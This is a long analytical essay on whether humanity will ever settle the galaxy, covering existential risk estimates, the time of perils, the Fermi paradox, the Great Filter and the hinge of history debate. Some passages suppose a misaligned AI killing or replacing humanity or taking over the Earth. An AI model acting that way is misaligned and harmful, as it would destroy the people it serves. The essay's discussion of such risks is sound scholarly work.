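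Natural disasters alone are probably too rare to make extinction nearly certain. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural risk in the next century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, shown in the first row of the table, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving for 100,000 years. Near-certain extinction requires a larger risk from human activity, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 2100 at 1 in 6.

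That total is misleading as evidence for the skeptical view, because Ord attributes about 60% of it, a 1 in 10 chance, to AI. An AI that replaced humanity might settle the galaxy, which would make the skeptical view false. When a reader asked whether a galaxy run by one misaligned AI would really be "wild", Karnofsky replied that it would be remarkable to live in the century, or even the 100,000 years, that produced it, since people then might still have been able to influence its values.

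AI could still cause extinction without leaving a successor. Another reader, evelynciara, pointed out that advanced AI depends on fragile electricity and communications systems, which might fail in the same disaster that killed humanity. An AI might also be capable enough to help someone make a lethal virus but unable to run mines and factories on its own, so it would stop working soon after its operators died.

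Permanent collapse would keep humanity from spreading through the galaxy, just as extinction would. A commenter, Cricket7, argued that farming depends on the unusually stable climate of the last 10,000 years or so, and that civilization could not recover once that stability ended. Baum and colleagues think survivors would likely recover agriculture, so a collapse caused by climate would probably be permanent only if the climate became too unstable for farming anywhere.

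### The time of perils

A person can believe that the risk is high today and still expect humanity to last, provided that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If the risk is *r* for the first *N* centuries and a lower value *r*ₗ afterwards, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is

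(1 − *r*)ᴺ × (1 − *r*ₗ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᴺ.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the chance of survival is 58%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead, the chance is about 10%, and if it lasts 50, about 1 in 77,000. The later risk must also be very low. If it fell only to 1% per century after two centuries at 20%, the chance would be about 1 in 35,000.

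Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting such a fall in risk. He criticizes people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe now saves very little of the long future that is supposed to make prevention so valuable. Both beliefs can be true only if the period of high risk is brief and the later risk is tiny. Yet people usually blame today's high risk on powerful technology, and technology will probably become more powerful.

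Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting the risk to fall anyway. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he complains that supporters of this view rarely explain how. Ord, for example, hopes that humanity will become more united. But uniting the world would give the government of a country with 5% of the world's people only 20 times as many people to protect, and the government of India or China less than seven times as many. Even if a government then cared 20 times as much about the risk, the change would be far smaller than the argument needs.

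Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk can rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the cause of the danger, while most of the worry is about technology. Technology can also make safety measures dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which Thorstad doubts because each country would rather leave the expense to others.

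Settling space might itself reduce the risk. Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends this idea and warns that skeptical arguments could delay or prevent settlement. The settlement advocate in Do the Math's *Space Case* (2025) likewise calls it the only long-run protection against almost all existential risks. Thorstad agrees that it would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a very small part of the total. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow people to Mars, and settlements around other stars are many millennia away, in his view. Even a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build, according to a study that Gottlieb cites in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*

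Rendall replies that some settlers would leave to get away from everyone else, and that if they refused all messages, dangerous information could not reach them. A commenter called titotal answers that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could send weapons instead, since even a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. That seems right for the solar system but is less clear for settlements many light-years away, which would have longer to prepare. Until such distant settlements exist, a few colonies near the Earth would reduce the risk much less than a galaxy-wide civilization.

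Thorstad's paper deliberately omits the possibility that AI ends the time of perils. He told Pierson and Gibert that nobody had set out the argument in an academic paper, and that the longest version he could find was one or two paragraphs in an online comment. Rendall discusses the argument in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Creating superintelligent AI may be more like a single trial than a risk that returns every century, because humanity need not repeat the transition if it survives. A benign AI might then control the other risks. This would not help if every new system brought a fresh danger, and a world that relied on one AI for its safety would be in serious trouble if that AI failed. Even so, AI is the most plausible way for the risk to fall a thousandfold within a few centuries, so omitting it leaves a considerable gap in the case against a time of perils.

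Thorstad does not predict extinction, and he told his interviewers that he did not think existential risk was very high. If the risk is already 0.01% per century, humanity will probably last for 100,000 years even if the risk never falls. To be nearly certain of extinction, a person must believe that the risk is substantial and will stay that way.

Uncertainty about the risk makes near-certainty even harder to justify. Suppose someone thinks the steady risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% per century. The chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is then about 45%, the average of 90% and almost zero. Using the average risk of 0.505% would wrongly give 0.6%. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk will probably stay at 20%, but gives a one-in-five chance to the favourable time of perils described above, should put the chance of surviving at about 12%.

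Thorstad might object to that one-in-five figure. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he criticizes the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which people give an unsupported claim a small but significant probability and then rely on enormous stakes to make it important. The objection has less force here because this calculation doesn't multiply anything by the value of the future. But the result still depends on the probability chosen, and someone who gave the fall in risk a one-in-a-million chance would be almost certain of extinction. That person would need a strong reason to be so confident that such a fall will never happen.

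### How modest chances add up

The last of the five routes is that someone else prevents expansion. Aliens might reach the rest of the galaxy first, or already be here in hiding, or we might live in a simulation whose makers would not let us spread. These aliens or makers, too, would have to stop every attempt.

A person can think each obstacle is fairly unlikely to stop humanity from spreading through the galaxy and still expect that one of them will. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each chance applies only if none of the obstacles above it has already stopped the expansion.

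| Obstacle | Chance that it stops expansion | Chance that expansion is still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse, with no successor | 30% | 70% |
| Impossible engineering | 10% | 63% |
| Nobody able to expand does so | 20% | 50% |
| Aliens or simulators prevent it | 5% | 48% |
| Settlements do not last | 15% | 41% |

No single obstacle here has more than a 30% chance of stopping the expansion, but together they give a 59% chance that it never happens. Each chance needs to be conditional on the rows above it because the obstacles affect one another. For example, a strong world government might lower the risk of extinction but also be better at enforcing a ban.

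Getting from 59% to near-certainty is much harder. Doubling every figure in the middle column raises the total only to 88%. To reach about 99%, all five would have to be 60%, or one would have to be close to certain, which requires a strong claim, such as that nobody will ever break a ban or that the risk of extinction will never become small.

The skeptical view is therefore not extraordinary at a credence of 60 or 70%. Karnofsky, who thinks it more likely than not, agreed with evelynciara that simple extinction "would not be particularly wild", but he objected to treating it as definite or overwhelmingly likely. MichaelStJules put the chance of large-scale settlement at about 50%. When making decisions, MichaelStJules would not use a figure below 10% or above 90%, and wanted a very strong argument before considering one as extreme as 1%.

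## What does the absence of visible aliens tell us?

Most of the obstacles that might keep humanity from spreading through the galaxy would also face other species, so the absence of visible aliens is evidence about humanity's chances. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Later writers turned his question into the Fermi paradox, which is that even slow settlers could cross the galaxy in about a hundredth of its age, yet nobody seems to have done so.

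Karnofsky's case depends on why we see no aliens. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would place us "extremely early in the history of an extremely unusual star". Signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would change his view substantially, because whatever had stopped those beings from expanding would probably stop us too.

The lack of alien settlers is much stronger evidence that nobody is out there than the lack of radio signals. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate how likely we were to receive a signal during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed one. They let life on each habitable planet advance or relapse at random, and count only planets close enough for us to detect. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of contact is below 42%, and it is below 6% if life elsewhere usually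 takes as long to develop as it did on Earth. At 42%, silence is only 1.7 times (1 / 0.58) as likely if nobody is out there as if somebody is. At 6%, this ratio, the Bayes factor, is 1.06, so silence is almost no evidence.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) divided the path from dead matter to a galaxy-scale civilization into nine steps: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled organisms, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilization like ours, and finally an explosion of colonization. If nothing has completed the path, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls the improbable part the Great Filter.

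Let *a* be the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours, and *b* the chance that such a civilization then expands on a scale we would notice. Hanson counts about 10²¹ stars in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. If none of them has produced an expansion, then

*a* × *b* is probably no more than about 1 in 10²¹.

If *a*, the fraction of stars that produce a civilization like ours, is one in a million, then *b*, the chance that such a civilization goes on to spread, can be no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵. In that case humanity will almost certainly never spread. If *a* is 1 in 10²¹, *b* could be close to 1. The easier it was for life to get this far, the worse our prospects look, so Hanson argues that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news.

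A filter ahead of us would have to stop every civilization, because one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that this filter is depopulation, a fate like Jones's Empty Planet. But a chemical accident that happens on one planet in 10²¹ is easier to believe in than a social problem that stops every one of a million billion civilizations.

The absence of visible aliens is relevant only to whether expansion ever happens. It cannot help us choose between the radical and conservative views, because even 100,000 years is very short on the galaxy's timescale.

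### Why best guesses mislead

People who find the empty sky puzzling usually begin with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n* × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*𝒸 × *L*.

Here *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ the fraction with planets, and *n* the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. *L* is how many years a civilization stays detectable. Multiplying the best guesses for these terms often gives thousands or millions of civilizations.

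Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this method creates the paradox by treating guesses as if they were knowledge. An example with two factors shows the problem. Take a galaxy with ten billion habitable planets. Suppose we think the chance that life starts on a planet is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion, and we think the same, independently, about the chance that life then develops technology. This gives four equally likely cases:

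| Chance that life starts | Chance that it develops technology | Expected number of civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹⁴ |

In three of the four cases the galaxy is almost certainly empty, so we should have put the chance of an empty galaxy at about 75% from the start. Looking only at averages makes an empty galaxy seem impossible. Each factor averages about 0.05, and multiplying the two averages by ten billion gives 25 million civilizations. That average is correct, but it comes entirely from the first row.

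The effect also appears with less extreme alternatives. Sandberg and his co-authors also multiply nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With every factor at its midpoint of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When the factors vary over their full ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

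"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" applies two approaches to the Drake equation. The first combines other researchers' published guesses for each term at random, which gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The second uses the paper's own ranges for each term, which raises these chances to 52% and 38%, even though the average number of civilizations in the galaxy is still 27 million.

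These are the chances before looking at the sky. The table shows how they change with different observations.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
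| No lasting settlement in our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is the range for the origin of life, which has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That range alone implies a 42% chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion, so much of the result comes from this assumption. The authors defend the range on the grounds that nobody knows how the first self-copying systems arose, and their first approach, which used only published guesses, still left a substantial chance that we are alone. The second assumption, which affects the last row of the table, is that civilizations generally settle the galaxy. If they almost never do, the absence of settlers is little evidence of how many civilizations there are.

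Seeing no aliens lowers our estimates most for the terms we know least about. In the last row, the median fraction of planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 in 10³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues therefore think the filter is probably behind us and that the silence is very weak evidence of coming extinction. Someone who holds the skeptical view needs better evidence for it. This would change if scientists could estimate the past steps to within seven powers of ten, or if the chance that a civilization becomes detectable turned out to be just as uncertain.

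### Was intelligence a lucky accident?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet will probably stay habitable for only another billion years or so. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier. If it usually takes about as long as a planet stays habitable, the match is a coincidence, since the two processes are unrelated. Carter preferred to think that it usually takes far longer than any planet stays habitable. Intelligence would then evolve on only a few planets, by luck, and tend to appear late in the time they are habitable.

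Carter attributed the delay to a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. Hanson illustrates their timing with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the last two take about 14 minutes each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about 14 minutes are left over. When all the hard steps are completed in time, they should therefore be spaced roughly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the available time.

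The Earth's history fits this fairly well. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on two candidates close to Carter's own, the genetic code and symbolic language.

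Mills and his co-authors think the steps may not have been hard. A step can look unique because later lineages that took it could not compete with the first, or because they died out without a trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once captured photosynthetic bacteria and made them permanent parts of themselves, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done nearly the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, nobody today would suspect that they had existed.

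Changes in the environment could also explain why humans appeared so late. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9% of the Earth's history. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and they accept that the build-up of oxygen could itself have been a lucky accident. Still, their alternative weakens the argument from timing. If they are right that intelligence evolves readily on planets like ours, something else must explain why we see no aliens, and a filter ahead of us becomes more likely.

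Researchers also disagree about how easily the first step, the origin of life, happens. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years, which might suggest that it starts easily. Carter replied that observers always find themselves on a planet where life started, however rarely that happens. The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire rejects this reasoning, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). In *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), he compares the origin of life to a person's conception. You must exist to ask whether your parents used contraception, but your existence is still evidence that they did not. If the chance of conceiving is 20% without contraception and 1% with it, your existence favors the hypothesis that they used none by a Bayes factor of 20.

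The comparison is persuasive for one couple. But there are billions of planets, and only those where life starts can have inhabitants to wonder about it. Whether Earth is more like the one couple or the winner of a huge lottery depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses hard steps to argue that humanity is surprisingly early. If civilization requires *n* hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them in time *T* rises as *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times more likely to produce a civilization. So if the planets of small, long-lived stars are habitable, nearly all civilizations should appear long after ours.

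The proposed explanation is that new civilizations have a deadline for appearing. "Grabby" civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no others can appear, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must be early. The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and the number of hard steps. It treats humanity's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization. We see none, which suggests that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, since their light would then reach us only shortly before they did.

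On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. That would leave humanity plenty of time to settle this galaxy, even after a delay of 100,000 years. But the model also implies that if even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy, civilizations like ours have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. So anyone who gives humanity a good chance of spreading should expect us to be the first civilization in the galaxy.

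The predictions are much less secure than their numbers make them look. They depend on the hard steps that Mills and his co-authors question, and on planets around long-lived stars being suitable for life. The number of steps is also hard to estimate. Hanson and colleagues get about 4 steps from the time the Earth has left and about 12 from how quickly life appeared.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* reaches a related result without hard steps. If just one galaxy in a million had launched self-spreading machines at a tenth of light speed, they would by now have filled half the universe. Such machines must therefore be extraordinarily rare, unless we are in one of the few gaps they have left. If they make the places they reach uninhabitable, we could hardly have evolved outside such a gap, so an empty neighbourhood is weaker evidence about the universe as a whole than it appears.

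### Common but unseen

Some astronomers think technological life could be widespread. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, point out that only one planet in the solar system has obvious signs of life, but four have working human technology on the surface or in orbit. Machines can spread to places where nothing lives and can outlast the species that built them. Detectable technology might therefore be more common than detectable life, even if few planets with life ever produce it.

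This is a good reason to search, but it makes the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. The more easily technology spreads and the longer it lasts, the more surprising it is that no alien technology has reached us. Astronomers who search for aliens reply that they have examined only a tiny part of the sky. Their reply explains the lack of signals much better than the lack of alien settlers.

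Alien settlers may be hard to detect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could spread without collecting energy on the scale of a galaxy. Surveys would then rule out only conspicuous civilizations, and a search for artefacts on the Moon might be more useful. Others have suggested that aliens deliberately leave our region alone, as a nature reserve. Hanson doubts this, because the owners would learn less from each additional reserve, and guarding them all against poachers would take a lot of resources.

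If there is a one-in-five chance that settlers would leave no sign we could recognize, the 99.6% credence that we are alone in the galaxy falls to about 84%. Karnofsky adds that our situation would still be extraordinary if hidden aliens existed but let us expand.

### The empty sky and forecasts about AI

Shmi, a user of the online forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI in *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* (2026), which contrasts two rules of thumb. The first is that trends usually continue, which Shmi takes partly from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander admits that every exponential curve must eventually flatten, but finds this an annoying reply to forecasts about AI. The second, the Copernican rule, is that humanity is probably not special. If AI here is going to take over the Earth and use ever more energy, the same should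 have happened around many other stars, and astronomers should see the results. They don't, so Shmi concludes that either we are unique or something stops the trend. Humanity's energy use has already grown about ten-million-fold, and Shmi expects a limit before it grows by roughly as much again. That limit might be some other kind of self-destruction, so Shmi recommends worrying about the Great Filter instead of an AI takeover.

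The main weakness, as one reply to the post points out, is that astronomers see no AI that has destroyed its makers, but they also see no civilization that has survived its AI and expanded. If civilizations are extremely rare, the sky looks empty in either case, so the silence favors neither forecast about AI (the Bayes factor is 1). The silence is evidence against the combined claim that civilizations are common and that their machines usually expand, and people can respond by rejecting either part. Sandberg and his co-authors offer good reasons to reject the claim that civilizations are common.

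The post also argues that grabby aliens in our local group of galaxies would have reached us by now. That is probably true, but the grabby aliens model does not predict any that close, because it predicts that each grabby civilization will eventually control at least 100,000 galaxies, far more than the local group contains.

The absence of visible aliens shows that AI takeover is a poor candidate for the Great Filter. To explain that absence, AIs would have to destroy nearly every civilization and then almost never spread through space themselves.

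### How a discovery would change the odds

The table shows how finding life or technology elsewhere should affect the skeptical view. The starting figures are invented. They rest on three assumptions: the filter is in exactly one place, humanity never expands if the filter is ahead, and humanity otherwise has a 50% chance of expanding.

| Discovery | Filter at the origin of life | Filter between first life and us | Filter ahead | Chance that humanity never expands |
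|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Microbes with a separate origin | 0% | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| Relics of a civilization that never expanded | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Finding alien microbes would shift the odds only moderately, because the filter could still lie in the evolution of complex cells or intelligence. Finding relics of an alien civilization would be far worse news, especially if it happened soon after people started looking, because that would suggest that civilizations like ours are common but fail to spread. Either discovery would make both the radical and conservative views less credible.

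Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, argues that any sign of alien life would be bad news unless it came from a civilization big enough to see across astronomical distances. Seeing such a civilization in a distant galaxy would prove that expansion is possible and make the skeptical view less likely, while seeing one in our own galaxy would mean that somebody else had got here first.

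Two possible signs of life received wide attention in 2025, but neither was confirmed. In April, astronomers led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported hints of dimethyl sulfide in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away. On Earth, this gas comes mainly from living things. Other teams analysed the same observations and found the evidence weak. In September, NASA announced that a Martian rock sampled by its Perseverance rover contained a "potential biosignature", a pattern of minerals that microbes can produce but that might also form without them.

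Even proof of life on Mars might not tell us much about the filter, because meteorites have travelled between Mars and the Earth, so life on both planets could have a single origin. Life on K2-18b would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily. As a broader test, Mills and his co-authors suggest studying the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. If plenty of them are rich in oxygen made by living things, neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis can be the main part of the filter.

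## How improbable is it, before the evidence, that we live at a decisive time?

We can't work out from the absence of visible alien civilizations whether an expansion into space would begin this century or in 100,000 years. The usual objection to the radical view is that its timing places us among the few people, out of all who might ever live, who could influence how everything turns out. Hardly anyone can be born at such a time, so anyone who seems to have been has reason to suspect a mistake.

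The debate about this suspicion takes its name from a sentence the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011: "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He had written something similar in 1984 but never defended the claim at length in print. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) made the claim precise enough to test and concluded that it is probably false.

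### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources then. On his version of the hinge of history hypothesis, people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live in our civilization. He suggests reading "among the most influential" as "among the top million".

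Influentialness depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and had the chance to talk him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. Influentialness also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

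MacAskill chose this measure because it bears on whether to spend money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows in 200 years by a factor of

1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

If an investment's return also exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of the economy grows sevenfold. People who want to help the distant future therefore have a reason to invest and let their successors spend. Investing here includes recruiting others who share their aims. The main reason to spend now would be that today's opportunities are exceptionally good. Even if our time is very influential, a donor could do better by waiting for a more influential one.

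### The base-rate argument

MacAskill sets his prior using the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class. If *m* of the *n* people in the class have some property, your prior for having it should be *m*/*n*. For example, the prior that a particular Scot is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

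To apply the rule to influence, he needs a figure for the number of people still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, about a tenth of the present level, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If humanity settled a thousandth of the galaxy's 100 billion stars on the same scale, there would be 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The prior for being among the million most influential would then be

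10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion, which is roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

Even from this higher starting point, reaching a credence of 1 in 10 requires very strong evidence. The odds have to rise from about 1:100 million to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million (MacAskill rounds it to 10 million). A randomized trial that barely reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The arguments that we live in a time of perils, or that AI will soon lock in somebody's values, are informal, and few outside critics have examined them in depth. MacAskill doubts that they deserve three million times as much weight as such a trial.

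### Why the claim is fishy

A tiny prior is not always a serious obstacle. Shuffle a pack of cards and deal them face up in a row. The prior for the exact sequence in front of you was about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but you rightly believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, with each suit running from two to ace, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, MacAskill's reason is that

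P(not shuffled) × P(perfect order | not shuffled) ≫ P(shuffled) × P(perfect order | shuffled).

Even if there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the dealer forgot to shuffle a new, sorted pack, that is a far more likely explanation for a sorted deal than a fair shuffle, which would produce that order with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. The ordinary-looking sequence has no similar explanation, since forgetting to shuffle would not make it more likely. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and a mistake would easily explain why it seems true. He thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is fishy because poor reasoning could easily make an ordinary time look decisive.

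He expects such mistakes for several reasons. Current events are easier to notice than past or future ones. People who want more work on preventing extinction, as he does, may exaggerate the danger without meaning to. Earlier generations also thought their own times were decisive. Before the state of Qin unified China in 221 BC, its adviser Li Si urged the king to attack his rivals, saying this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

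In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill (2019) estimated how much such false alarms weaken the evidence. If we lived at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see signs of it. Suppose people in just one ordinary century of the last 10,000 years would have seen equally impressive signs. The chance of seeing them at an ordinary time is then about 1%, so the Bayes factor is at most 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

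This limit applies to signs in general, but some signs are much more specific. Nobody in Li Si's time could point to machines that did a quarter of the research needed to build better machines. A sign with no precedent might have a false-alarm rate far below 1%, but we can't establish that from a record of only 100 centuries.

### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill also makes an argument from past trends that does not require a prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They had no idea how long humanity might last and held moral views that most people now reject. MacAskill would rather such people had passed their money on to us than spent it themselves. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1970, who had never heard of nuclear winter. If knowledge is the main reason influence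 has grown, and knowledge keeps improving, later generations should be more influential than ours.

In a comment on the 2019 version, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned the claim that earlier generations could have done little. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and early in the twentieth century people worried about engineered plagues. Those who start early can also take the best opportunities. Founding a research field, for example, does far more good per person than making an established one 1% larger. Later people could therefore have less influence even if they know more.

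MacAskill accepts two arguments for the hinge of history hypothesis. One is that everybody still lives on a single planet. One disaster could reach us all, people can communicate almost instantly, and any given sum is a larger share of humanity's resources than it would be if we had spread to other planets. He thinks this should raise our credence in the hypothesis a good deal, but humanity might stay on Earth or in the solar system for thousands of years, so the argument doesn't single out our century.

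The other, which he considers the strongest, is that growth is unusually fast and cannot continue for long. Faster invention makes people more likely to discover the technologies that determine the future. Someone who thinks it only 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should think it at least 10% likely that we are among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% per century. But if growth exploded and reached its limits within two centuries, the fast period would last about four centuries, including the two already past. The same 10% would then give each century 2.5%, so the probability depends partly on whether the radical view is right.

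Both considerations reflect how early we live. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the prior probability of being among roughly the first 100 billion, as we are, is 1 in 10 trillion. Someone who expects that many people has therefore already accepted 13 of the 18 powers of ten of improbability in MacAskill's prior. Karnofsky similarly thinks we have many reasons to consider this century special before looking at AI in any detail, and he uses the conservative view to argue for a higher prior.

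### Mogensen's replies

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis differs from Parfit's. Parfit meant a time when humanity's survival was in doubt, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and becomes very numerous. If we knew that version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction soon can also accept.

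With this change, the prior is no longer tiny. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the prior for being among the top million would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, the prior is E(1/*N*), where E is the average over the possible values of *N*, weighted by probability. It is a mistake to use 1/E(*N*) instead.

In Mogensen's example, the 7.7 billion people then alive have a 10% chance of being the last generation. Suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people follow. Then

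1/E(*N*) ≈ 1 / (0.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸,

E(1/*N*) ≈ 0.1 × (1 / 7,700) + 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 0.000013.

The correct prior is about 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's. The gap arises because his prior uses the average of *N*, which depends mostly on the possibility of a vast future, when it should use the average of 1/*N*, which depends mostly on the possibility of a short one.

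The mathematics is right, but it helps the radical view less than it seems to. Almost all of the 0.000013 comes from the case in which we are the last generation and nobody ever settles the galaxy. If humanity survives, the prior is still one in a million trillion, and the radical view is about a future in which something from Earth survives. In March 2020, MacAskill had added a note to his 2019 post saying that he meant the prior to assume that civilization has an enormous future.

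Still, the two cases are hard to separate. If people today face a 10% risk of extinction and can reduce it, they are highly influential even if humanity survives. Someone who thinks it almost impossible for people to be this influential and for humanity to survive must deny either that the risk is substantial or that anyone can reduce it, and a count of future people is weak grounds for denying either.

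Mogensen also finds a conflict between MacAskill's two arguments. The argument from past trends requires people today to be more influential than any earlier generation. But at least 100 billion people have already lived, so the self-sampling assumption gives a prior of at most 1 in 100,000 that we are among the million most influential so far. MacAskill's evidence for a trend also mostly compares us with earlier people, and little of it shows whether influence rose from one earlier period to the next.

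The boundary between spending and investing is unclear too. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a religion's values as direct spending. Even if we could settle the boundary, a steady rise in the value of direct spending would not by itself be a reason to wait, because investing might always have been equally valuable. To decide between spending and saving, one has to compare how much good each does at the same date.

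### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord thinks MacAskill's argument depends mostly on the choice of prior. In a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, he objects to spreading credence evenly over a future whose length nobody knows. Some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, also prevent any later ones, so later centuries should be less likely to contain the decisive event.

He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every period, but we have no idea what that chance is and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If *n* periods pass without the event, its chance in the next period is

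1 / (*n* + 2).

Ord assumes humanity is 2,000 centuries old, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. He prefers a related rule, based on a Jeffreys prior, that gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1. The formula becomes 1 / (2*n* + 2), which gives 1 in 4,002.

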